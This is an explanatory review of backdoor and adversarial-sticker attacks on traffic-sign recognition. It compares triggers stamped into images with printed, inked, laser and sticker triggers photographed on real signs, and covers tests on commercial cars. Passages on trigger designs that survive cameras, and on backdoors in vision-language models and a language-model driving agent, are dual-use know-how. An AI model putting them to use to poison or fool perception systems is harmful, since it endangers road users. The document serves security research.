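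These defences rely on poisoned pictures producing unusual activity inside the network. A bright artificial square is easier to detect than a bandana or a tattoo, which resembles things that already appear in photographs. The network therefore processes a picture containing a bandana or tattoo much like any other. Results on stamped GTSRB pictures may overstate how well a defence works against a trigger made from an ordinary object.

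Using an ordinary object also has a drawback for the attacker, because similar objects can activate the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues photographed people in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves and masks. More than half of these accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. They activated the sunglasses backdoor only about 20% of the time, apparently because three volunteers wore glasses in the clean photographs. When the researchers removed those three people from the training data, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it every time. Adding correctly labelled photographs of other bandanas reduced accidental activations of the bandana backdoor but didn't eliminate them.

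### Printing and photographing the picture

In *Invisible Poison*, a 2021 paper from the networking conference INFOCOM, Ning, Li and colleagues used GTSRB in their physical tests. For their clean-label attack, they trained a network to turn a trigger picture into what looks like random grain, then blended the grain into pictures of the target class. In the digital test, they blended the grain into a stored picture and gave that file to the poisoned network. In the physical test, they displayed or printed the altered picture and photographed it.

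| Dataset and poisoning rate | Grain, stored file | Grain, photographed | Redesigned trigger, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, 1% | 96.9% | 0.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB, 0.5% | 91.2% | 0.5% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet10, 1% | 97.2% | 6.2% | 95.8% |
| ImageNet10, 0.5% | 91.1% | 7.9% | 90.2% |

The photographed grain almost never worked on GTSRB or ImageNet10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The original trigger picture, before its conversion to grain, did no better, with a success rate of 0% on GTSRB at these two poisoning rates. So Ning and colleagues designed a new trigger with bolder shapes, which still worked when photographed. They trained it to produce the same response as the grain after simulated damage such as cropping and JPEG compression.

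Their main comparison uses different triggers for "digital" success (the first column) and "physical" success (the last column), so the gap of one or two points between them doesn't show the effect of photographing a trigger. When the same trigger was photographed, success on GTSRB at a 1% poisoning rate fell from 96.9% to 0.5%.

The redesigned trigger in the table also covers the entire picture. On ImageNet10, at a 1% poisoning rate, success fell to 20.6% with a trigger 44 pixels wide in a 224-pixel picture, and to 6.5% at 22 pixels. Hiding an 88-pixel grain pattern in the training pictures and using the 22-pixel trigger only in the test recovered most of the loss, raising success to 80.2%. On the crop of a 60 cm sign, 22 pixels out of 224 would be about 7 cm, but the paper doesn't report this test for GTSRB.

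The photographs in this study show flat pictures of signs, so they capture the image quality lost through a printer, a screen and a camera, but not the effects of a sticker on metal, daylight or an approaching car. Every physical rate for GTSRB is a multiple of half a percentage point, so there were probably about 200 photographs per setting. The stated poisoning rate for some GTSRB tests is 10%, above the 5.7% maximum for a clean-label attack on the full training set, so the team must have used a smaller set or calculated the rate differently.

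*BadCLIP++* gives a comparison for a plain patch, though it uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The researchers printed the triggers as stickers, put them on fruit, dishes and food packages, and photographed them with two phones.

| Attack | Stamped pictures | Photographed stickers |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 97.00% | 17.86% |
| TrojVQA | 98.25% | 16.00% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 0% |
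| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 65.03% |

The models' clean accuracy was about 75% on the phone photographs and 59% on the standard test pictures, so poor photographs are unlikely to explain the drop in attack success. The four attacks' success rates differ by at most three points on pictures with stamped triggers and by as much as 65 points on photographs of real ones.

### What a stamped GTSRB score establishes

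A high score for a stamped trigger shows that the altered pictures used in training were enough to teach the network the pattern, and that the network still classifies ordinary signs correctly. The score is also a fair estimate of how well the attack would work if an attacker could edit the camera's pictures before they reached the classifier. That would require access to the car's software, and an attacker with such access would probably have easier ways to cause harm.

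An attack's score with a stamped trigger is a poor guide to how well a physical trigger would work, and it can be too high or too low. A fixed white square that succeeds 95% of the time on the benchmark might fail almost completely on a road. Varying the trigger in training might lower the benchmark score by a few points, as it did when Xu and colleagues ran such an attack on GTSRB, but make the attack work much better on real signs. Ranking attacks by their stamped scores could therefore put a less dangerous attack above a more dangerous one.

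Researchers could narrow the gap between digital and physical triggers without making a physical one. They could move the trigger by two or three pixels in the 12,630 test pictures, tilt it, darken it or blur it, and report the attack's success rate for each change. If the rate fell sharply, there would be little point in testing a printed sticker.

If the attack success rate held, the next step would be to photograph the real object on real signs. The controls would be the same signs without the object and an untampered network tested on the marked signs. Gu and colleagues ran the second control with their yellow square. The number of signs matters more than the number of photographs, because 30 pictures of one sign share the same sticker, weather and background. Even if a trigger worked on all 20 randomly chosen signs, it could still fail on up to 14% of signs at 95% confidence, because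 $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$.

Researchers would also need to know how often harmless marks set off the backdoor. In the stamped test, nothing else is likely to match nine pure white pixels in one corner. A backdoor that tolerates changes in position, size and brightness is more likely to respond to a patch of snow or an unrelated white sticker on the sign. A developer who saw those errors might look for the cause.

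## What have tests on real signs found?

Several groups have planted a backdoor in a sign-reading network, put the trigger on a real sign and photographed the result. All of them report that the trigger worked, often more than 90% of the time. But only three of the groups published both a stamped and a photographed success rate for the same kind of trigger, and most left out basic facts such as how far the camera stood from the sign. These gaps weaken the apparent support for using a high stamped success rate to predict success on the road.

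### A tilted stop sign

In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a sign's tilt as the trigger, with nothing added to the sign. They rotated GTSRB pictures by 15, 30, 45 or 90 degrees in software, relabelled them as 20 km/h limits and trained a network on the poisoned set. They chose rotation partly because it should keep working as a car approaches, since the sign grows in the frame but its tilt hardly changes.

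They then turned a real stop sign to each of the four angles, using a phone taped to it as a spirit level, and took 30 photographs outdoors at each angle. They ran these photographs through the same networks they had scored on rotated GTSRB pictures. Software rotates the whole picture, including the background, but a real sign turns in front of scenery that stays upright, so this also tested whether the networks had learned the tilt of the sign or of the scenery.

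The table gives the attack success rate for all 24 combinations, first on GTSRB pictures rotated by software and then on photographs.

| Poisoned training pictures (approx.) | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 stop signs | 15% / 0% | 62% / 60% | 69% / 70% | 65% / 56% |
| 10 stop signs | 57% / 24% | 73% / 71% | 79% / 90% | 86% / 86% |
| 20 stop signs | 66% / 52% | 87% / 88% | 90% / 94% | 92% / 88% |
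| 118 signs of all classes | 32% / 1% | 60% / 37% | 62% / 66% | 65% / 76% |
| 392 signs of all classes | 58% / 14% | 80% / 64% | 81% / 93% | 81% / 94% |
| 1,176 signs of all classes | 72% / 49% | 88% / 89% | 89% / 97% | 88% / 98% |

In the top three rows, both numbers are for stop signs, so they can be compared directly. At 30 degrees or more, they differ by at most 11 points. At 15 degrees, the photographs did worse in every row of the table, by 14 to 43 points. Wu, Wang and colleagues suspect that outdoor conditions disturb a small rotation more than a large one. They also note that ordinary signs often lean a little, which makes a 15-degree tilt hard for a network to distinguish from a normal sign.

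In the bottom three rows, the first number covers signs of every class and the second only the stop sign. That probably explains why the photographs did better at 45 and 90 degrees. The diamond-shaped priority sign looks the same after a quarter turn, so a network can hardly learn to tell a turned one from an upright one, and such signs lower the average over all classes.

Across the 24 combinations, the correlation between software score and photographed rate is about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. This is the best published evidence that software scores give some indication of physical ones, but the match is much looser than the correlation suggests. The eight combinations with software scores between 57% and 66% had photographed rates from 14% to 76%. All seven combinations that scored above 85% in software also scored above 85% on photographs.

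All the photographs show the same stop sign against the same background. Every rate measured on them is a multiple of 1/90, so the team probably trained three networks per combination and tested each on the same 30 pictures. Repeating the training averages out chance differences between networks but adds no new signs, weather or distances. The team also blurred, compressed and added noise to the photographs of the tilted sign. Compression and noise lowered the rate by at most about ten points, but blur lowered it by about 30, which matters for a camera in a moving car.

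A developer's training choices can also change the result. When the team randomly tilted the training pictures by up to 15 degrees, as developers sometimes do to make a network more tolerant, the 15-degree trigger's success rate in software tests fell from 57% to zero, while the 45-degree trigger's rose from 79% to 86%. The team didn't repeat the photographic test on those networks. They also collected 1,213 extra pictures, but used them to make poisoned pictures for the software experiments, and these are not photographs of a physical trigger.

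### Chipped paint and a coloured filter

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems*, tested two triggers that a passer-by would probably overlook. One imitates paint flaking off the edge of a sign, and the other is a coloured filter over the car's camera. They poisoned 5% of the pictures in GTSRB and in TSRD, a Chinese set of sign pictures, and trained two kinds of network on each set.

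For the paint trigger, they altered ten real signs and took 1,000 photographs.

| Training set and network | Stamped | Photographed |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet50 | 99.7% | 93.5% |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 99.2% | 91.7% |
| TSRD, ResNet50 | 96.3% | 92.9% |
| TSRD, VGG16 | 96.1% | 91.5% |

Although the loss was only three to eight points, the first network's failures rose from 3 in 1,000 to 65 in 1,000. If the team took about 100 photographs of each sign, a single sign on which the trigger usually failed could account for all 65. The GTSRB networks scored about three points higher than the TSRD networks on stamped images, but less than one point higher on photographs. The stamped scores therefore correctly predicted that the trigger would work on photographs, but not which networks it would work better on.

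The results for stamped and real filters are similar but probably describe different triggers. On GTSRB the stamped rates were 98.4% and 96.5%, and three real filters gave between 91.5% and 96.2%. The stamped rates are for a colour shift that a search program had picked, while the real filters had their own colours. Jiang and colleagues probably trained a separate network for each real filter, since the clean accuracy differs from filter to filter. A single network could hardly have responded to all three, because they had trained their networks to ignore other filters, and a random filter set off the backdoor only 0.07% of the time.

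The physical results also contain a copying error. The four clean accuracies for VGG16 on GTSRB match the four for ResNet50 on TSRD to two decimal places, which can't be a coincidence. The attack success rates next to them differ, so the mistake may not affect the main result, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences in these numbers.

Paint often chips off real signs, so accidental triggering is a bigger worry with paint-chip triggers than with most others. Without countermeasures, a random pattern of chips activated the GTSRB backdoor 88% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues added correctly labeled pictures with random chips to the training set, the rate fell to 0.05%. Both rates were measured in software. Photographing naturally weathered signs would be a better check, and the team could have done it without altering any signs.

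### Spots of laser light

In *LASERGUIDER*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a spot of laser light on the sign as the trigger. They trained on 16,130 crops in 66 classes, cut from the Chinese street scenes in TT100K rather than from GTSRB, and drew a simulated laser spot on 806 of the crops. Their target was a sign telling drivers to stop and give way.

Their photographs are the most varied in this group of studies. In city streets in China, one person shone a laser pointer at a sign from more than 30 m away while another photographed the sign with a phone from 5 to 30 m. They publicly released the resulting 676 photographs, which show signs in 32 classes with a red, green or blue spot. They cropped each photograph themselves so that the sign was complete and centred and filled most of the picture. An untampered network never gave the attacker's answer on these photographs, so the laser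 alone doesn't cause that mistake.

The first version of the attack succeeded less than 40% of the time with every colour. Xu, Chen and colleagues then varied the simulated spot's position, size and transparency, and whether it had a bright centre. They tried 34 values in total for each colour, retrained the network each time, and kept whichever value did best on the photographs. The final success rates were 90.5% for red, 93.2% for green and 95.3% for blue. Drawing the spot at random positions made the largest difference, which fits the earlier finding that a trigger trained in one fixed place fails when it moves by a few pixels.

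The team measured these rates on the same photographs it used to choose the settings, so the rates are too high as estimates for new photographs. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

The gain of more than 50 points is too large to be chance, which moves a rate based on about 220 photographs by two or three points. It is less clear whether settings that suit one phone and one set of streets would suit another camera. The team used the same settings on other kinds of network, where success ranged from 71% to 99.5%, but tested those networks on the same photographs.

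Xu, Chen and colleagues give no success rate for the simulated spots, although they could have measured it with their existing test crops. The first version would very likely have scored high, as stamped triggers usually do at 5% poisoning. If so, this would be a clear case of an attack that succeeds often with stamped triggers but less than 40% of the time with photographed ones. The published numbers aren't enough to check this.

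### Two separate inks

Two groups with no authors in common have used fluorescent ink that is invisible until ultraviolet light falls on it. Each describes its attack as the first of its kind.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FRBAT*, trained four kinds of network on GTSRB, and on a Belgian and a Chinese dataset, with 5% of the pictures poisoned. Their stamped trigger, a green patch with an irregular outline, succeeded between 95.1% and 99.8% of the time on GTSRB. For the physical test, they fixed a sign to a tripod on a closed road and photographed it by day and by night, from 1 to 4 m away and from up to 25 degrees to either side.

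By day, the ink worked 90% to 100% of the time at 1 and 2 m. The results for 3 and 4 m are "N/A" because the pattern was not clearly visible. At night, the rate was at least 90% up to 3 m, and between 50% and 100% at 4 m, depending on the angle. A car at 50 km/h covers 4 m in about 0.3 seconds.

The daytime success rate averages 95% over the positions where the ink showed, but 47.5% if the other positions count as failures, as they would for an attacker. A stamped trigger is always visible, so the stamped score can't include such failures. The photographed rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten photographs for each position.

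For one network on GTSRB, Wu, Liu and colleagues report a stamped-trigger score of 97.5% in their main comparison and 94.5% in a later experiment with the same poisoning rate and patch size. Differences of three points between stamped triggers therefore mean little here.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, used ink that glows red and tested other kinds of model, namely two detectors (YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN) and two vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. They assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process, a stronger position than slipping pictures into a dataset. They also tested effects other than a changed label. In some runs the ink made a sign go unnoticed, and in others it made the model read a blank panel as a stop sign.

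The test used 104 photographs of signs 60 cm wide, taken with the phone and the lamp both 5 m away and the surrounding light at 1,000 lux. Success rates ranged from 94.2% to 100% across all the models, goals and training sets. That is a range of 98 to 104 successes, so a difference of at most six photographs determines the ranking of the models.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the test conditions, which few of the others did. When they raised the light from 1,000 to 3,000 lux, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 88.5% on Faster R-CNN and from 96.2% to 83.7% on MiniGPT-4, one of the vision-language models. Open daylight is usually above 10,000 lux, so the ink should do even worse in ordinary daylight. But they also report 91% to 96% success in sunny weather, which is better than at 3,000 lux. Both results can be right only if they took the sunny photographs somewhere quite dim.

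Success also dropped sharply once the camera was more than 20 m from the sign. Yuan and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to read it. At 50 km/h, a car covers 20 m in about 1.4 seconds. They acknowledge that they tested only the models, not a whole vehicle. They also trained the detectors on GTSRB and TSRD, whose signs fill most of the picture, so near-perfect scores on clean pictures are little evidence of how well the detectors would find a sign in a street. They give no stamped success rates.

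### A sticker, with a detector in the loop

Reif, Stolz and colleagues, in *The Image Scaling Attack*, came closest to the two-stage design that some cars use. They trained a classifier on GTSRB and put a YOLOv8 detector in front of it. The detector found the sign in a photograph, and the software cropped it with a 10% margin and passed it to the classifier. Yuan and colleagues also used detectors that located the sign themselves. In the other studies, the researchers cropped the photographs by hand or did not mention cropping.

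The trigger was a yellow patch whose shape, size, shade and position varied from one training picture to the next. A person looking at the full-size poisoned pictures would not see the patch, which appeared only when software shrank them to the classifier's input size. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the classifier labeled pictures stamped with the patch "100 km/h" 99.0% of the time.

For the physical test, the team put yellow stickers on real signs and report that the classifier then read the signs as 100 km/h limits with high confidence. Pink and green stickers, a useful control, had no effect. They write that the trigger worked reliably in varying light and at different angles and distances, but they give no number of photographs and no success rate. *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification* (Reif, 2024), a longer account of the same work,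 includes example photographs and adds that the system can process video and run on small robot cars, but it also gives no physical success rate.

The team also tested a second trigger, a green rectangle that always had the same shade, size and position. In this clean-label attack, stamped success reached 99.8% when they poisoned half of the target class. They mention in passing that the trigger was harder to reproduce on real signs, because the sticker had to be close to the trained shade and in roughly the trained place. So two triggers with stamped scores of about 99% behaved differently in front of a camera. This is what one would expect if varied training makes a trigger sturdier, but without success rates the evidence is only anecdotal.

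*PatchBackdoor* (2023) tests a related attack that doesn't modify the network. The attackers put a printed sheet below the sign, which makes the network respond to a trigger, in this case a model car. The team tested the attack with their own classifier on photographs they had taken of signs from different angles. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, and clean accuracy was 90.7%. This shows that a printed pattern can work in front of a camera, but it isn't evidence about backdoors that a network learned from GTSRB.

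### The tests side by side

The table covers the studies that planted a backdoor through training. For chipped paint, it leaves out the coloured filters, whose stamped and photographed versions don't match.

| | Wu, Wang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Xu, Chen and colleagues | Wu, Liu and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Reif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | tilted sign | chipped paint | laser spot | green ink | red ink | yellow sticker |
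| Training data | GTSRB | GTSRB, TSRD | TT100K crops | GTSRB and two others | GTSRB, TSRD | GTSRB |
| Stamped success | 15–92% | 96.1–99.7% | not reported | 95.1–99.8% on GTSRB | not reported | 99.0% |
| Photographed success | 0–98% | 91.5–93.5% | 90.5–95.3% | 50–100% where the ink showed | 94.2–100% | not reported |
| Photographs | 30 per angle, one sign | 1,000 of ten signs | 676 | not reported | 104 | not reported |
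| Distance | not reported | not reported | 5–30 m | 1–4 m | 5 m in the main test | varied, no figures |
| Viewing angle | not reported | not reported | varied, no figures | up to 25° either side | not reported | varied, no figures |
| Light | outdoors, level not reported | not reported | outdoors, level not reported | day and night | 1,000 lux in the main test | varied, no figures |
| Crops | not reported | not reported | by hand | not reported | model finds the sign | by a detector |
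| Moving camera | not reported | not reported | no | no | no | not reported |

None of these studies gives a success rate for a camera in a moving car. Where the distance is known, it is mostly short.

### Why the published rates run high

The researchers chose nearly all of these triggers because they expected them to work when photographed. Wu, Wang and colleagues ruled out changes of size because a sign's size in the image changes as a car approaches. Yuan and colleagues built their training pictures from photographs of the glowing ink in different light, and Xu, Chen and colleagues adjusted theirs until the photographs gave good results. None of them tested the usual GTSRB corner square, which on a road would be a white card hanging off the lower right of the sign. The high rates are therefore evidence about triggers designed to work on real signs, and most stamped triggers in the literature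 were not designed for that.

Publication adds a second filter. A paper that presents a physical attack needs the attack to work, so a group whose sticker failed would probably change the sticker or drop the experiment. Suppose that a share $q$ of triggers with high stamped scores also work in front of a camera, and that researchers publish a working physical test with probability $a$ and a failed one with probability $b$. Among the published tests, the share that worked is then

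$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

If only 20% of such triggers survive a camera, and researchers publish 80% of the successes but 5% of the failures, then successes make up 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%, of the published results. The three input percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that a run of successful papers is compatible with a low value of $q$.

Papers do report some failures, usually before describing a version that worked. One version of the laser spot scored below 40%, and Ning and colleagues redesigned their trigger after the grain pattern failed in photographs. These cases suggest that first attempts often fail, but there are too few to estimate how often.

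Some of the studies also tested only a few different signs. Even a perfect record on ten random signs would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to a quarter of all signs. The studies are less independent than they look, since the chipped-paint paper and *FIGhost* share four authors.

A real attacker would also discard the triggers that fail and keep one that works, so selection is part of the threat. One genuine success is enough to show that someone could build a working physical trigger for a sign classifier, and these studies report several, at least at short range with a still camera. But these selected successes don't show that a trigger with a 95% success rate when stamped onto images would also succeed about 95% of the time on physical signs.

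### Has anyone compared several triggers both ways?

Testing whether the stamped score predicts the physical one requires both scores for several different triggers with a spread of outcomes. None of the studies with real signs has that. Wu, Wang and colleagues come closest, with 24 pairs of scores, but all of them are for one kind of trigger on one stop sign. Their result shows that more poisoning and a larger tilt help the attack in both settings, but not whether a tilted sign, a white square and a faint pattern with equal stamped scores would do equally well outdoors.

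Jiang and colleagues have two kinds of trigger, but one of them probably isn't the same trigger in both settings, and every score is above 90%, so there is little variation to predict. Reif and colleagues have two patches and no physical success rates. Wu, Liu and colleagues write that they compare their ink with six digital and seven physical attacks. They measured the six digital attacks only on stamped pictures. For the seven physical attacks, they give photographs of the triggers and discuss how easily people would notice them, but report no success rates.

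The closest thing to a proper comparison is a set of experiments in *BadCLIP++* that put stickers on food and dishes, not road signs. Four attacks with almost equal stamped scores had very different success rates in photographs. If the same held for signs, the stamped score would be useless for choosing between triggers. A test on signs would have to include the plain white square and triggers built for the camera, fix the list of triggers before anyone takes a photograph, and publish every result. It would also need more than a handful of triggers, because with only four, the rankings by stamped score and by success in photographs would match by chance one time in 24.

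## Do results on benchmark models carry over to cars on sale?

The tests on cars that people can buy use evasion attacks, which fool a model that has not been tampered with. Nobody seems to have published a test of a backdoor in the sign reader of such a car, probably because the tester would have to get altered pictures into the carmaker's training data or tamper with the car's software. An evasion test only requires sticking a printed pattern on a sign and driving past.

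### The nearest backdoor tests

Backdoor researchers have come closest to real driving with lane detection, which finds the lane markings that a car steers by. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes tests on real roads with a small unmanned vehicle and a research vehicle running Apollo, Baidu's driving software. With the trigger in view, the small vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn. The paper presents the road results as example pictures.

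A "real vehicle" in this literature can also be a small laboratory robot. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) tested its attack on a Jetbot, an open-source robot, and counted the attack as successful if the robot left its lane. The robot also left its lane in 5% to 10% of runs on a clean road.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports a test with real traffic cones. The team placed them at four closed-road sites and took 100 photographs by day and night. The trigger worked in 57% of the photographs, a lower rate than in simulation. When software added rain, blur or occlusion, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%. The largest drop is about a fifth of the original rate, though the team calls the drops slight.

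One test used a pre-release commercial vehicle from an unnamed vendor. *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a backdoor in a driving program that relies on a language model. The trigger was an A4-sized picture, which the vehicle recognised in 8 of 10 runs. The researchers attribute the two misses to distance and angle. The backdoor wasn't in a sign classifier, so the result offers little evidence about triggers learned from GTSRB.

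### Three published attacks on four cars

For a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They don't say which four, but the candidates are the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognizes only stop signs, two recognize only speed limit signs, and one recognizes both.

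Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks, which aim to stop a car from detecting a sign. Carmakers keep their models closed, so an attacker has to design the pattern on a public model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the car. Three published hiding attacks had passed such a transfer test with physical signs: RP2 (the 2018 sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the three groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Against the models they were designed for, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Poor reproduction is therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

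Wang and colleagues designed each of three attacks on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for the stop sign and the 25 mph limit sign. The four cars gave five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogates, that made 30 combinations, and each got three runs. They drove on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 m from the sign at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. They used the later point for speed limits because all three cars that read them waited until then to show the new limit.

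| Attack | Success on unseen models, original paper | Successful runs, stop sign | Successful runs, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 12 | 0 of 18 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 12 | 0 of 18 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 12 | 0 of 18 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 6 of 36 | 0 of 54 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. The other two, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLOv5, worked in every run, and both hid the stop sign from the car that reads both kinds of sign. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6.67% of runs, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

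The published scores were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. FTE had by far the best record on unseen models, including a successful test on one unnamed car, but it never worked in these tests. RP2 had the worst record but produced one of the two perfect results. Two successes are too few to show that the ranking is reversed, but they are enough to doubt that the original scores predict which attack will work on a given car.

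With only three runs per combination, zero successes don't rule out a fairly effective attack, because an attack with a 63% chance of working would still fail all three runs about one time in 20. Wang and colleagues reply that the car has many chances to detect the sign in each run, and that 30 runs per sign would take at least ten hours per car, during which the light would change. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure counts every sale by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

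### A sign that is no longer there

Wang and colleagues looked for a reason for the low rate and found that most of the cars kept signs in memory after they were out of view. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. A speed limit came up on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and a stop symbol stayed on until the car had passed it. The fourth car, which reads only stop signs, no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds.

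They call this spatial memorization, because the car drops a sign once it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes. Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to make a false one appear. Suppose the car gets $n$ chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the attack works at each chance with probability $p$, independently of the others. A hiding attack has to work every time, because a single correct detection puts the sign into memory:

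$$P(\text{sign hidden}) = p^n$$

An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once. It fails only if it fails at all $n$ chances, which happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{false sign shown}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The table works this out for ten chances.

| Success at each chance ($p$) | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
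| 80% | 11% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 60% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

An attack that has a 95% chance of working at each opportunity hides a sign on about 60% of approaches, but makes a false sign appear on practically all of them.

Wang and colleagues calculate the number of chances as $d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time it needs to store a sign. In their parked-car test, $t$ was one second or less. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 30 m in 2.2 seconds, so ten chances would mean a $t$ of about a fifth of a second. At the 5 mph of the rooftop tests, the same car would get about 62 chances, and the 95% attack would hide the sign on only 4% of approaches. If the formula is roughly right, the slow driving made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be at road speed.

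Treating the chances as independent is a simplification. Two frames taken a fraction of a second apart show the same sticker in the same light, so an attack that works in one will usually work in the next. If all the chances in one approach succeeded or failed together, both probabilities would equal $p$. At $p$ = 95%, the true probability of hiding a sign therefore probably lies between 60% and 95%, and for a false sign between 95% and 100%. The chance of success also changes with distance. Wang and colleagues allow for this by measuring a rate for each 5 m stretch and combining the rates, but they still treat the stretches as independent.

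They then recalculated the results of the three hiding attacks on stop signs, using printed patterns outdoors at up to 30 m. The table gives the average share of frames in which each attack worked, followed by its estimated success against a car with memory, averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

| Attack | Known model, frames | Known model, with memory | Six unseen models, frames | Six unseen models, with memory |
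|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack fails against a car that remembers detected signs if the car detects the sign at any point on its approach. On the model it was designed for, RP2 worked in essentially every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, so such a car would nearly always detect the sign at that range.

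On the unseen models, the three attacks succeeded in an average of 39.1% of frames, or 12.6% once the formula accounts for memory. On the cars, the comparable figure is 16.7% of stop sign runs. The closeness of 12.6% and 16.7% is encouraging for the formula, but it could be luck because only two combinations of attack and car succeeded. Long memory doesn't fully explain why attacks fail on cars. The car that dropped signs from memory within 20 seconds still displayed the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs, and the car on which two attacks worked has a long memory.

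### A backdoor that turns a stop sign into a speed limit

This backdoor must make the car miss the stop sign and read a speed limit in its place. If the car stores the signs it reads, producing the speed limit is easy for an attacker, since one wrong reading is enough. Hiding the stop sign is harder because when a stamped trigger fails on GTSRB, the network nearly always gives the correct answer, so each failure would be a chance for the car to store the stop sign.

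Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on what the car does when it reads the same sign in two different ways, which they did not test. With a 95% success rate at each of ten independent chances, the possibilities look like this:

| What the car does | What the attacker needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both readings | The trigger works every time | 60% |
| Keeps the first reading | The trigger works at the farthest chance | 95% |
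| Keeps the latest reading | The trigger works at the nearest chance | 95%, but the driver may see the stop sign on the way |

The 95% in the second row is optimistic, because the sticker looks smallest when the car first reads the sign. The third row applies to an attacker who swaps one speed limit for another. The car shows a limit only as it passes the sign, so the driver would never see earlier correct readings, and the last reading comes when the sticker looks largest. A backdoor that makes the car read 30 as 120 may therefore be easier to carry out than one that makes it miss a stop sign, at least in a car that keeps the latest reading.

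### Why the usual benchmark networks are a poor guide

The models that researchers attack also affect how serious an attack looks. Many papers on evasion attacks use one of two small networks, either GTSRB-CNN, usually trained on the German pictures, or LISA-CNN, usually trained on the American LISA dataset. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained these two, a third network built for signs (CNN-STN) and five general-purpose image networks on both datasets.

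In one test, researchers computed a subtle pattern to make a stop sign read as a 45 mph limit. With LISA as the training set, the three networks designed for traffic signs gave that answer with 80% to 95% confidence. Of the five general-purpose networks, ResNet18, DenseNet and EfficientNet gave it with 31% to 47% confidence, while MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted the attack. These percentages are the networks' confidence in one answer, not success rates over many pictures. The sign networks have no clear advantage in accuracy to justify using them. On GTSRB, ResNet18 read 99.18% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 98.91% for GTSRB-CNN.

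Pavlitska and colleagues also printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. They tested only the three sign networks this way, so the evidence that general networks are harder to fool comes from stored images. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Network | Trained on LISA: subtle / visible pattern | Trained on GTSRB: subtle / visible pattern |
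|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% / 100% | 1.7% / 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.0% / 61.0% | 2.7% / 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% |

The training data matters at least as much as the network. LISA-CNN is highly vulnerable after training on LISA but fairly resistant after training on GTSRB. Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that LISA's smaller size is the cause. The LISA-trained CNN-STN gave the attacker's answer with 99.99% confidence on the digital image with the visible pattern, but never gave it on the printed version.

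Repeating a published attack can also give a lower score. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, rebuilt the GRAPHITE attack on a GTSRB classifier for the European Commission's research centre. The original software had scored 77.5% under simulated changes of viewpoint and light, and their version scored 75.4%. Its score fell to 55.0% with a different set of simulated changes, and to between 7% and 18% when they combined small errors in placing and printing the patch with changes of brightness, saturation and perspective. In a laboratory test on a real stop sign, slightly adjusting the camera changed the result.

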